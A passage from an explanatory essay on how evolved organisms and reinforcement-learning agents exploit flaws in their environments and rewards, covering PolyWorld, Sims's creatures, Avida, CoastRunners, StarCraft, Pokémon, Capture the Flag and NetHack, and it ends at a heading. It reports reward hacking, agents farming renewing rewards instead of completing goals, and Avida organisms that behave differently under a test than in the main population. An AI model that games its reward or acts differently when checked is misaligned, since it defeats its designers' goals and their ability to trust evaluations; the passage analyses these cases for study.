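where aᵢ is how active the neuron for behaviour i is, from 0 to 1, and kᵢ is the price of that behaviour. Organisms make up the loss by eating, for which they have to be on top of a piece of food.

Each organism has two stores of energy, one for health and one that sets its value as food. An attack drains only the health store. When that store reaches zero, the organism dies and becomes food worth whatever is in the second store, so a victim can die with plenty of energy left for its killer to eat.

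Two organisms reproduce when they overlap and their mating neurons are both active above a threshold. The child gets a mixture of their genes, with some mutations. The genes set its size, strength, top speed, lifespan and network layout, but not its connection strengths, which start at random and change with experience.

Most random networks do nothing useful, so PolyWorld adds a new organism whenever the population drops below a minimum. The new organism is either random, a child of two organisms from a list of the best so far or, rarely, a copy of the best one ever. The program ranks organisms by a score for eating, mating, living a full lifespan, dying with energy to spare and moving. Once a population keeps up its numbers by its own births, the program stops adding organisms and the score no longer matters. From then on there is no written reward, and a behaviour spreads if the organisms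 that show it leave more descendants.

### Four simple species

Yaeger used the word "species" for any group of organisms that behaved alike, and he nicknamed four of the simplest. Three of them lived in worlds where the edges of the plain worked differently.

The *frenetic joggers* were the first population to sustain itself. Their world had no walls, an organism that left on one side reappeared on the other, and food and mates were plentiful. The joggers ran straight ahead at full speed with their eating and mating neurons always active. They bumped into enough food and mates to survive and reproduce, and since nothing blocked their way, they had little to gain from steering.

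The *edge runners* lived where the edges were solid and ran laps around the border. Some died along the way and left food for the rest. A runner could also find mates easily by going a little faster or slower than the others, running the opposite way, or stopping. On a later web page, *Polyworld Movies*, Yaeger describes a population that ran for most of its life, then stopped and had three or four offspring with passing runners, much as an ambush predator waits for prey where many animals pass.

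Running along the edge works well only if others do it too, because a lone runner would find few bodies and few partners. The edge runners also benefited from a cap on population size, which the program imposed only to keep the computing manageable. They bred fast enough to reach the cap, and organisms that behaved differently could then no longer reproduce.

The *dervishes* lived on a plain with open edges, where any organism that crossed the border died at once. They constantly turned in modest circles, which kept them away from the edges but still brought them into contact with food and each other. This behavior lasted for many hundreds of generations, although the amount of fighting kept changing, and waves of aggression spread from one group to the next.

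The fourth species, the *indolent cannibals*, hardly moved at all.

None of the four species needed to see. Yaeger suggested treating such simple ones as "null hypotheses" about animal behaviour. Organisms that steer badly end up against walls and in corners because these stop them, so a crowd in a corner is not in itself evidence of a strategy. Once a crowd has formed, though, mates are plentiful there, and staying may become an advantage. Only later populations, with a different network design, slowed down to graze, sought out food or followed one another.

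### Why the cannibals stayed at home

The cannibals lived next to their parents and offspring. They mated with their neighbours, fought them, killed them and ate them. According to *Polyworld Movies*, no other kind of population appeared for a while, and Yaeger began to worry.

The obvious explanation is that they stayed for the meat. A fault in the simulated world also made the meat unusually easy to produce. The program gave every newborn a good supply of energy without taking any from its parents, so each birth added energy to the colony.

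Some bookkeeping shows how much this could matter. Let b be the energy that a newborn receives, c the energy an organism spends per time step and L the average length of a life in steps. A colony with a steady population of N has N/L births per step. It gains Nb/L from births and spends Nc, so if nothing goes to waste when organisms eat the dead, it can do without any other food as long as

b ≥ cL.

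With made-up values of b = 100 and c = 0.5, an organism that lives for 500 steps uses 250 units of energy, far more than the 100 it was born with. If its neighbours kill it after 150 steps, it has used only 75, and whoever eats it gets the other 25. Killing the young and replacing them quickly would therefore feed the colony.

Yaeger changed the rule so that each parent had to give its child a share of its own energy, and the parent's genes set the size of the share. Births no longer created energy and every action still burned it, so a colony that lived only on its own dead would eventually run out. After the change, the behaviour appeared only in occasional bursts near the corners, where organisms with poor motor control tended to collect. Yaeger still saw clusters and drifting swarms, but never again saw the large static colonies. This is good evidence that the free energy had made those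 colonies so common.

He also tried removing the food that organisms leave when they die. If cannibals stayed at home to eat each other, this should have eliminated their colonies, but such colonies still emerged. Yaeger, who calls them "more like lazy, umm, maters" in *Polyworld Movies*, concluded that the main benefit of staying was a ready supply of mates, and that the first explanation, which gave them their name, was wrong.

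The experiment shows that the colonies could form without cannibalism. It is weaker evidence that mates were the main attraction, because Yaeger reached that conclusion by elimination. He gave no figures for how often colonies formed with and without the bodies, so the food may still have helped. A more direct test would have been to let organisms reproduce alone and see whether they still stayed together.

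The two results also seem to conflict, because the colonies didn't need to eat the dead but nearly disappeared once parents had to supply their offspring's energy. Free energy at birth may help even when nobody eats the dead. In the invented example, a newborn can live for 200 steps without eating. Yaeger's organisms typically had their first offspring after about 100 steps, so a family could keep itself going on the energy given at birth alone, and the quickest way to find a mate was to stay put. Once parents had to supply the energy for each child, they had to go and find food. This explanation works only if Yaeger removed the bodies while births were still free, and his paper doesn't give the order of the two changes. If he removed them afterwards, the experiment explains only the flare-ups.

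### Faults in the world and faults in the score

The cannibals' behaviour suited their world, but Yaeger had meant to build a different one, so the flaw was in the environment. The reward can't have been misspecified, because a self-sustaining population in PolyWorld has no written reward.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories of evolving programs that surprised their makers, and groups badly chosen scores separately from software bugs. Karl Sims, who evolved creatures made of jointed blocks in the early 1990s, supplied an example of each. His badly chosen score was average speed over ten seconds on land. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over instead of walking. The simulated gravity was correct, and a real tower would also pick up speed as it fell, so the fault lay in the score. Sims fixed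 it by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

In water, some of his creatures twitched small body parts very fast and shot forward at impossible speeds. Here the score was reasonable and the physics was wrong. Sims's simulator used Euler's method, which treats forces as constant during each small step of time. When it simulates a weight vibrating on a spring, it multiplies the energy at every step by

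1 + ω²h²,

where h is the length of the step and ω the rate of vibration. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a slow movement at ω = 2 gains 0.04% per step, which hardly matters. At ω = 50 the gain is 25% per step. Fast twitching was therefore a source of free energy, much as newborns were in PolyWorld.

Nick Cheney and others found another such source when they evolved soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Very small robots evolved, and their lowest cells sank into the ground during the long steps before the program detected it. The program then pushed the cells out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate across the floor. Cheney's team had to raise the minimum size, add damping and change how the simulator chose its time steps.

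A useful check is to ask whether the behaviour would still score well if the simulator worked as designed. The falling towers would, but the twitching swimmers would not. Suspiciously good results early in a search are another warning sign. Robert Feldt expected a long search for a way to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, but he had near-perfect solutions almost at once. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed, and the program recorded a force of zero.

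It isn't always clear whether a fault lies in the environment or in the score. William Punch used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with the physicists' model of the forces between atoms as the score. The program put all the atoms at the same point, which the model didn't rule out. Since the model was both the environment and the score, the fault was in both. PolyWorld is less clear than the swimmers for a different reason. The program followed its rule for newborns exactly, and the rule was a flaw only because Yaeger wanted energy to balance. Whether something is an environment flaw therefore also depends on what the designer intended.

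Yaeger later ran PolyWorld with a permanent written reward for the complexity of the organisms' neural networks. According to *Polyworld Movies*, complexity grew to about three times the highest level in an earlier set of runs without that reward, yet the organisms never took much notice of food. This may have been because the food, which kept moving behind growing barriers, was hard to exploit, rather than because the reward didn't cover foraging. Natural selection hadn't done well in that setting either.

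### One strategy for two environments

In Avida, another artificial-life system, the organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves. Lehman and colleagues report an experiment in which Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with frequent mutations, while excluding mutations that made them copy themselves faster. He measured each new mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population stayed level for a time, then began to rise. The organisms had stopped copying themselves in the test environment.

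Selection under two sets of rules is enough to explain this behavior, though it sounds like deception and Lehman and colleagues compare it to playing dead. Fast copying was an advantage in the main environment but fatal in the test. The two environments also differed in ways that could affect how an organism ran. Organisms that stopped copying in the test and copied quickly in the main environment left more descendants than those that behaved the same in both. Someone who watched only the test would have thought they were sterile. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population, so that a single set of rules applied.

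### From watching to measuring

Yaeger's 1994 report is mostly a record of what he saw. He described his monitoring tools as more for building intuitions than for detailed analysis. He reported only on runs in which a population became self-sustaining. Because he kept changing the program, he accepted that many early results would be hard to reproduce exactly.

Yaeger also did not calculate the best that an organism could have done in any of these worlds. Selection favours whatever beats the neighbours, which can fall well short of the optimum. Running along the edge was good enough to take over a population, but there may have been a better strategy that no organism tried. The optimum would also be hard to calculate, because it depends on what the other organisms do. Yaeger did propose checking PolyWorld against foraging theory, as engineers check a fluid simulation against a known solution.

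He later carried out a test of this kind with Virgil Griffith. Griffith and Yaeger, in *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures*, placed a band of food at each end of a square world and counted the organisms in each. Suppose food arrives in two patches at rates F₁ and F₂, and that N₁ and N₂ foragers share it equally. Each forager gets F₁/N₁ in one patch and F₂/N₂ in the other. Anyone in the worse patch gains by moving, so the movement stops only when the two are equal, which means that

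N₁/N₂ = F₁/F₂.

Ecologists call this the *ideal free distribution*. A patch with 80% of the food should hold 80% of the foragers.

| Share of food in the richer band | Share of organisms there, bands of equal size | Share of organisms there, food equally dense |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 62% |
| 70% | 70% | 73% |
| 80% | 76% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 94% |

The match is close, but it is stronger evidence about the population than about its members, which could divide themselves correctly between the bands and still feed inefficiently. The organisms also had a head start, because they descended from 90 copies of an ancestor that Griffith and Yaeger had designed to move towards food. When the population reached its maximum size, the program removed the lowest-scoring organism to make room for each newborn, so a score written into the program still had some influence.

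In these runs, new food appeared in the richer band with a fixed probability, regardless of where organisms had eaten the last piece. Griffith and Yaeger then changed the rule so that food always reappeared in the band where it had disappeared. Almost every organism then crowded into the richer band. Crowding was no longer a disadvantage, although this behavior looks like a serious mistake by the standard prediction. If one band always contains 80 pieces of food and an equal-sized band always contains 20, an organism finds food about four times as fast in the first, however many others are eating there. As long as the organisms don't eat a large part of the food in a single step, the richer band is the best place for all of them. The standard formula failed because it assumes that foragers have to share a limited supply.

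Other researchers vary the world from the start and compare what evolves. Todd, Wilson and colleagues (1994), in *The blind breeding the blind*, gave their creatures no senses and no memory, only fixed probabilities of eating, moving, splitting in two or sitting still. They varied how densely food grew and how long it took to return. To avoid simply comparing rich worlds with poor ones, they held the average energy supply constant:

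energy supply = food per location × density / (1 + regrowth delay).

Different patterns of food led to very different behaviour, including looping movements that worked as a kind of clock. A creature that seems to wander in circles may therefore be well suited to a food schedule it can't perceive.

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, did this on a far larger scale, with populations of more than 60,000. Their organisms have no reward at any stage, and their networks change only by mutation between parent and child. In one world, a sea borders a beach. Organisms need water, energy and a building material called biomass, which they must collect before they can reproduce. Those without a compass sometimes stray onto land, fail to find their way back and die. Their biomass stays on the beach, so the sea gradually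 runs short of it and the population collapses. Organisms with a compass can evolve to walk inland, gather the biomass and return, which Bejjani and colleagues call mining. They counted mining as having emerged when the loose biomass on land fell at least 10% from its peak.

| Width of the square world | With compass: mined | With compass: died out | No compass: mined | No compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
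| 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Four runs per setting is a small sample, so the researchers ran another 192 in worlds of widths 128 and 512. A compass made mining appear about 35 times as fast (with a wide 95% confidence interval, from 14 to 89) and cut the extinction rate by 97%. A larger world made mining appear about six times as fast.

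Something like a learning failure occurred in the small worlds. At width 128, the three compass populations that began to mine survived to the end, while the one that never did died out. Mining was evidently possible and worthwhile there, but that population hadn't discovered it in time. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, gives a similar explanation in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), saying that a large population is less likely to be wiped out early, so useful behaviour has more time to take hold.

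The study also produced crowds in corners, like those in PolyWorld. In an all-water world, organisms that couldn't see beyond their own square gathered in the corners, and organisms with vision almost never did. A blind organism with a compass can reach a corner just by continuing to head south and west. Staying there may have been a reasonable policy for blind organisms, though nobody calculated whether it was the best one, and it would clearly be a poor choice for sighted ones. In worlds of width 512, the sighted populations averaged about 16,300 organisms and the blind ones about 7,300. Sighted organisms spent 26% of their actions moving and 53% eating, compared with 42% and 40% for blind ones. A view three squares wide supported about 10,300 organisms and a view of seven squares about 16,700, but widening the view to nine squares didn't increase the population further.

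Bejjani and colleagues also halved the damage done by the organisms' attacks, which normally kill at once. The organisms then attacked less often, and each attack killed fewer victims. The populations grew, and the organisms spent more time eating. Halving the damage again made little further difference. The attacks here depended on what the organisms gained by killing, whereas PolyWorld's cannibal colonies had kept forming even when there was nothing left to eat.

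## Agents that circle a source that renews itself

When food always grew back where it had disappeared, nearly all of Griffith and Yaeger's organisms crowded into the richer band. A renewing supply also kept a trained agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circling in one place instead of finishing the race.

### The boat in the lagoon

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people think the goal of CoastRunners is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players earn points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would still reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

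The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people playing a racing game mostly try to win the race. Someone who cared only about points might have found the lagoon too. But OpenAI also reports that the agent scored more than is possible by completing the course normally, which is enough to show that the score rewarded circling more than racing. The agent may still have circled inefficiently. If the fires and collisions slowed the boat down, it could have earned more from the same three targets by avoiding them.

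### How long to leave a patch alone

Ecologists have studied the same problem in animals whose food supply renews itself. A standard example is the pied wagtail, a small black-and-white bird that Davies and Houston wrote about in 1981. Johnstone (1994) explains in *Space use by passerine birds* that some wagtails defend a stretch of river where the water keeps washing insects onto the banks. A bird depletes each part of the bank as it feeds, and the insects take time to build up again. How fast a bird can feed at one part therefore depends on the *return time*, the time since a bird last depleted that part.

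Owners keep their return times long by searching the territory systematically and driving out rivals. An intruder doesn't know which parts are fresh, so it feeds more slowly than the owner. The owner often leaves an intruder alone if it lands on a part the owner has just depleted, since the intruder will find little and soon go. According to the nature blog The Rattling Crow (2024), wagtails may stop defending territories and gather in loose flocks when insects are very plentiful.

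A small model shows how long the return time should be. Suppose a bird has n patches, each of which gains food at rate c until it is full after R seconds. A circuit of all the patches uses k units of energy, and the bird can rest between circuits. If it starts a circuit every τ seconds, its net rate of gain is

nc − k/τ when τ is at most R, and

(ncR − k)/τ when τ is longer than R.

The first expression rises with τ and the second falls, as long as a circuit yields more energy than it uses. The best return time is therefore R, the time a patch takes to refill, provided the bird can complete the circuit that quickly. A bird that returns sooner travels more for the same food, and one that returns later leaves full patches unused. Johnstone adds that food left too long may attract intruders.

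The targets in the lagoon come back all at once instead of building up gradually, so a boat that arrives slightly early gets nothing. If the fastest possible lap takes L seconds and the targets take R seconds to reappear, the best lap time is the longer of the two. Under this rule, one would expect a good forager to arrive just as the targets reappear, as the agent habitually did.

A forager also collects more food if it visits at regular intervals. If a patch gains one unit of food per second and is full after ten, a forager that visits every ten seconds collects 20 units in 20 seconds. One that visits after five seconds and again after another fifteen collects only 15, because the patch stops filling during the long gap. Ohashi and Thomson (2005), in *Efficient harvesting of renewing resources*, simulated a fixed route and three other tactics, two of which used partly random movement. The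 fixed route always gave more regular visits than the random tactics, and it made the forager more competitive regardless of how the food renewed. Occasionally trying neighbouring patches was better only when many patches had no visitors.

Animals follow this pattern to varying degrees. Johnstone radio-tracked robins in Scotland and found that they visited their feeding patches in a regular sequence, although the detailed movement records came from only seven birds. He assumed, without testing it, that robins behave optimally. That assumption is reasonable for a bird shaped by natural selection, but it would be risky for a trained agent, which may have learned badly.

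### Bees that learn a circuit

Circuits can also emerge from trial-and-error learning. Mailly, Riotte-Lambert and Lihoreau (2025), in *How pollinator movement patterns emerge*, simulated bees that learn by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Each bee keeps an expected value Q for every flight from one feeding site to another. After a flight, it updates that value by the rule

new Q = αv + (1 − α) × old Q,

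where v is the nectar it found, scaled down for more distant sites, and α sets how fast it learns. It then usually picks the flight with the highest expected value, with some randomness. Nobody programmed a route into the bees, but they often settled into one.

The bees' routes were most repetitive when there were few feeding sites, the nectar renewed quickly and there were few other bees. Wide spacing between sites also made routes more repetitive, but this effect weakened or disappeared with fewer than ten sites. The lagoon, with three targets that kept coming back, meets the first two conditions.

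When sites refilled more slowly, the effect on the bees' routes depended on their memory. Bees that avoided a site for only 30 seconds after visiting it became less repetitive and collected less nectar. Bees whose memory matched the renewal time kept feeding well, and when a site took about 1,500 seconds to refill, they alternated between two routes. An observer who watched only two consecutive trips might have concluded that these bees had no routine.

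These are predictions from a simulation, and Mailly and colleagues know of no study that has examined how nectar renewal times affect bees' routes on a large scale. They also reviewed 86 sets of observations of animals, most of them nectar feeders, and found strict repetition of a single route in only 19%. It occurred mainly in experiments with a few feeders, predictable refills and little or no competition, conditions much like those in many video games.

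### When the boat should finish

The time the targets take to reappear should also affect whether the boat circles at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an episode lasts 200 seconds and each lap of the lagoon earns 3 points. Completing the course earns 40 points and ends the race. A boat that completes a lap every t seconds earns about 3 × 200/t points by circling, so circling beats finishing when

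600/t > 40, or t < 15.

If the targets allow a lap every 10 seconds, circling earns 60 points and the boat should stay in the lagoon. If they come back more slowly and a lap takes 20 seconds, circling earns 30 and the boat should finish. The threshold is 15 seconds per lap, or 14.3 if only whole laps count, because the boat then needs 14 of them to beat 40 points. The length of the episode matters just as much, because doubling the race to 400 seconds doubles the threshold to 30 seconds. A boat with 20-second laps should therefore finish the shorter race but circle in the longer one.

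This calculation assumes that the boat has to choose one plan at the start. If it can tell how much time is left, it can also circle first and finish just before the end. Suppose that getting from the lagoon to the finish takes 60 seconds:

| Seconds per lap | Circle for all 200 seconds | Finish at once | Circle for 140 seconds, then finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150 | 40 | 145 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 82 |
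| 15 | 40 | 40 | 68 |
| 20 | 30 | 40 | 61 |

Circling first always earns more than finishing at once, because the boat can still collect the 40 points at the end. Targets that renew more slowly make the boat finish, but late. A designer who checked only whether the boat crossed the line would think the problem was solved, even though the boat had spent most of the race in the lagoon.

Discounting gives the boat a reason to hurry. If γ is 0.99 per second, a finish 60 seconds away is worth 40 × 0.99⁶⁰, or about 21.9 points now. Doing one more lap first earns 3 points after t seconds but delays the finish by the same t seconds, so it is worthwhile only if

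0.99ᵗ × (3 + 21.9) > 21.9,

which means that t must be below about 12.8 seconds. With slower laps than that, the boat should head for the finish immediately.

All three versions of the calculation predict that finishing the race becomes a better choice when targets respawn more slowly, but they differ on when the boat should leave. Anyone with access to the game could check by changing the respawn time and retraining the agent. OpenAI's post gives no lap or respawn times and describes no such experiment, so the prediction is untested for CoastRunners.

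### Explaining the circling without excusing it

As far as the published scores show, the boat's policy suited its environment. The reward was also misspecified, because it ranked circling above the racing OpenAI wanted. The respawn time helps explain why circling earned so much, but it doesn't affect whether circling was acceptable.

DeepMind (2020) uses the case as an example of reward shaping, which means adding rewards for steps towards a goal, and calls circling the resulting optimal policy. "Optimal" slightly overstates the evidence, which shows only that circling scored higher than completing the course. In OpenAI's account, the points were also the game's own score, not something the researchers had added to a reward for winning. Their mistake was to assume that a score designed for human players would work as a goal for an agent.

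Slowing the targets down could stop the circling, but the reward would still give nothing for progress, so a longer race could bring the circling back. A bonus for finishing would address the problem more directly, but the size of the bonus needed would also depend on the environment. In the simple choice between circling and finishing, the bonus has to exceed 20 points if laps take 10 seconds and 80 points if they take 5.

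OpenAI proposed learning the goal from people instead. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to complete the course, or people could rate its attempts. It could also train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is usually to finish. These methods provide information about what the designers want, which data on respawn times cannot, but each can go wrong. OpenAI warned that an agent trained on many racing games might learn that leaving the road hardly matters, and then apply this where it matters a great deal. In a case described by Dharna and colleagues, people judged from video whether a robot was grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its claw in front of the object, where it blocked the camera's view and looked like a successful grasp.

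Dharna and colleagues draw from CoastRunners the general lesson that examining the reward function is not enough and "one must also consider the environment in its entirety". If items along a path reappear, a player rewarded for collecting them can earn more by staying beside a few of them than by following the path, even though the reward seems a reasonable way to get it to follow the path. They think the CoastRunners agent would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had had no lagoon.

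This is convincing for proxy rewards. A reward given only for winning the race would not have favoured endless circling on any track. Designers often use proxies anyway, because an untrained agent may almost never reach the real goal and so have nothing to learn from. The more a reward relies on intermediate achievements, the more carefully designers need to check whether an agent can repeat them without getting closer to the goal.

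### Enemies worth more alive

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, the renewing source of reward was the enemy's shields. The challenge is a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit and the agents have to cooperate to win. Its designers rewarded the agents for the hit points or shield points that enemy units lost, but units of one race, the Protoss, regenerate their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to eliminate these units and instead repeatedly let their shields recover and attacked them again.

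In a made-up example, an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, and its shields regrow by 2 points per second. Destroying it at once earns 150 points. Like the boat that circles before finishing, the agents can keep the enemy alive for another minute, earn up to 120 more points from its shields, and still destroy it at the end. Waiting stops being worthwhile if the enemy does enough damage in the meantime or if later rewards are heavily discounted.

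Against enemies that don't regenerate, each unit is worth a fixed number of points, and the same reward gives the agents no reason to spare one. Regeneration is an ordinary rule of StarCraft II, so the fault was in counting damage to regrown shields as new progress. Samvelyan reports that the cycle maximised the agents' reward, but he gives no scores for the alternatives, so it is hard to say how close to optimal the agents were.

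The same project also had a flaw in its environment. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without rewards for partial progress, in which scores rose and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they could control their units. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought quite competently. The researchers changed the rules at the boundary to stop this.

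Dharna and colleagues say they would have classed this case as a fault in the reward if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving. But the choice of repair doesn't change what caused the behaviour. The reward for winning was sensible, and leaving the area helped the agents only because the software handed the fight to another player. A foraging model would have needed a description of the software to predict this behaviour, whereas it might have predicted the shield cycle from the regrowth rate.

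### Flowers that kept looking new

Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, a long adventure game in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions before any major success. He first rewarded the agent for seeing new things, to encourage exploration. The program compared each screen with a collection of shrunken images of earlier screens. If none was similar enough, the agent earned a reward and the program added the screen to the collection.

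This worked at first, and the agent quickly learned to leave the room where the game begins. But once outside, it stayed in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. Their movements kept producing screens that the program counted as new. Whidden concluded that the agent earned more reward by watching the flowers and waves than by setting out on a journey.

Each image earns a reward only once, so this source doesn't renew itself. It is more like a large store of food in one place. If a view contained six moving elements and each could independently take four forms, it would have 4⁶, or 4,096, versions. For the agent, a supply that large can work much like one that never runs out.

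Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored images to count as new. The animations stopped earning repeated rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. This changed the written reward but not the game. The right threshold depends on the game, because it has to be higher than the difference a moving flower makes to the screen but lower than the difference made by walking somewhere new. The same threshold might fail in a game with larger animations.

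The diagnosis is less certain here than for CoastRunners. Whidden describes watching the flowers as much easier than travelling to the next town, but he doesn't compare the total rewards. An agent that kept walking would also have seen new screens, and might have found more water and flowers elsewhere. Staying could have been the best policy under the reward, or just an easy one that training settled on too early. The fix worked, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because removing the easy reward would help in both cases.

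Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem because an agent seeking novelty could get stuck in front of a screen of random static. Dharna and colleagues attribute the Pokémon case to the combination of a reward for novelty, random animation in the game and an agent that sees individual pixels. If the agent had received only a list of the objects in view, the movement of a flower's petals would not have counted as new. They warn that the problem might then recur in another form, since the agent could look for other ways to produce novelty from the information it receives.

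## Camping in Capture the Flag and NetHack

In video games, *camping* means staying in one area and waiting for something valuable to turn up. The boat in CoastRunners kept moving because it was collecting three targets, but a player who wants a single item can wait where it will reappear. DeepMind's agents camped in Capture the Flag, where human players consider it an ordinary tactic. In a 2021 contest for the adventure game NetHack, several entries stayed near the top of the dungeon, and the organisers called for better scoring.

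### Waiting for the flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team has a base with a flag. To score, a player must carry the other team's flag back to their own base while their own flag is there. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and returns to their base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins, and the map changes from match to match.

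Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because the signal came too rarely. The researchers trained at two levels instead. On the inner level, each agent had its own table of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag, and used reinforcement learning to increase the discounted total of these rewards. On the outer level, 30 agents played with and against one another. An agent that did badly against another copied the other's network and reward table, with occasional random changes, so reward tables that helped agents win spread. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), a later summary, describes the agents as learning from a single signal per match, whether their team had won. That is true of the outer level, but the inner level also used the game's points.

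Reinforcement learning discounted delayed rewards, but the match result was not discounted. The agents acted 15 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99 per action, so a reward five seconds away counted for 47% of its full value and one 20 seconds away for only 5%. A long wait for the flag could therefore help a team win while adding little to the total that reinforcement learning trained the agents to increase.

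Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 1,000 games of each kind of agent playing against scripted bots of moderate skill, and cut them into two-second clips. They described each step of a clip with 56 yes-or-no facts, such as which room the agent was in and whether each flag was at its base. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the clips into 32 groups by similarity, without being programmed to look for camping. The researchers interpreted one group as camping because the agent was in the opponents' base, waiting for the flag to reappear.

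Camping was observed only in agents with a *temporal hierarchy*, two linked networks of which one updates at every step and the other less often, initially every 5 to 20 steps. The slow network predicts what the fast one will do, and training penalises departures from the prediction, which encourages consistent sequences of actions. Agents without the hierarchy played the same game and were also selected for winning, but they didn't camp. A model of the environment alone would have predicted the same behaviour for both kinds of agent. If camping was part of the best available play, the simpler agents had failed to learn it.

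Some arithmetic shows why camping might help. Suppose that running between the bases takes 15 seconds, there are no opponents, and the flag reappears as soon as someone scores. Two players who always travel together need 30 seconds per capture, so they score 10 times in five minutes. Now suppose that when one player first takes the flag, the other stays at the opposing base and waits 15 seconds for it to reappear. From then on, neither player waits. One carries the flag home while the other runs back, so the pair scores every 15 seconds, for a total of 19 captures in five minutes.

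In a version of the game without opponents, agents with the hierarchy scored 37 flags per match, and agents without it scored 23. This fits the arithmetic, but the hierarchy may have improved other parts of their play. A more direct test would be to stop an agent from camping and see whether it won less often, but Jaderberg and colleagues report no such experiment. We also can't assume that a behaviour is useful just because a winning agent often does it. Midway through training, the agents often followed their teammates around, but they later mostly stopped.

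### Opponents who learn where you wait

The ambush formula, which calculates encounters from prey density and the speeds of predator and prey, doesn't fit a flag well. There is only one flag to wait for, it never moves by itself, and it always comes back to the same place. The nearest equivalent of prey speed is how often the flag returns. Running uses no energy, so the main drawback of moving is the time it takes. A camper, meanwhile, isn't defending its own base and may get tagged by an opponent.

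Suppose that the flag returns after 20 seconds on average and that a passing opponent tags a camper about once a minute. If both events happen at random, the chance that the flag comes first is

(1/20) / (1/20 + 1/60) = 75%.

If the opponents notice the camping and post a guard who tags campers every 10 seconds on average, the chance falls to 33%, and waiting may no longer be worthwhile. But a guard can't attack at the same time, so the opponents will want to guard less once the camping stops. Each team's best policy therefore depends on the other's. Alpern and colleagues analysed a similar contest between a searching predator and hiding prey, in which the best plan was to mix waiting and searching at random.

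Animals also respond to each other in this way. *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics* describes 540 trials in which predatory fish faced robotic prey. When the prey's escapes were predictable, the fish approached faster if the prey fled directly away from them. A model in which the predator's approach is fixed would wrongly predict which escape route is safest.

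Human players could exploit the trained agents' habits, at least on a map they knew. Two professional games testers played as a team against a fixed pair of agents. On a single complex map, they won consistently after six hours of practice by studying the agents' preferred routes, drawing maps and coordinating their captures to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time, even after 12 hours of practice.

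The agents' policy and the rules of the game stayed the same throughout, but the policy's success depended on how well the opponents knew it. Calling a policy environment-rational in a competitive game therefore means little without a description of the opponents. The measurements of camping came from games against scripted bots, which never learn, so the results can't show how well camping works against players who expect it.

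### Staying upstairs in NetHack

In NetHack, a player explores a dungeon of around 50 levels, retrieves an amulet and must then "ascend" to win. Death is permanent, and the next attempt starts in a newly generated dungeon. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest that drew 631 submissions, from trained networks to hand-written bots. The organisers ranked entries by the number of games won, then by median in-game score, then by mean score. No entry came close to winning a game, so the median score decided the ranking. The top entry's median score was 5,300, just above beginner level, whereas the average for human players who win is 6.98 million.

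Some entries kept their characters on the top levels, away from dangerous monsters. Hambro and colleagues name two that seem to have stayed on the first level, apart from accidents such as falling through a hole. They add that many teams raised their scores "at the expense of progressing into the dungeon".

This looks like reward hacking by trained agents, but Hambro and colleagues call the restriction intentional, and in at least one case it must have come from rules that people wrote. The contest report describes three entries in detail:

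| Team | Kind of entry | What chose where to go | What training shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend, the overall winner | Hand-written | Rules | Nothing |
| RAPH, first in the neural track | Hybrid | Rules | Fighting, when a monster was in view |
| KakaoBrain | Neural | Trained networks | The whole policy, with separate networks for five types of character |

RAPH's entry is one of the two that seem to have stayed on the first level. Its network took over only when a monster was near, so it can't have learned to avoid the stairs. The other entry came third in the neural track, and Hambro and colleagues give no evidence that it learned to stay on the first level either. RAPH's network did learn to wait during these encounters, in 11% of its actions, perhaps to let monsters come closer, though the team doesn't analyse why.

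One team in the contest released an improved neural network for other entrants to build on. During training, it often got stuck opening menus instead of playing. This was a learning failure, because opening menus earned no reward.

### Why the median favours caution

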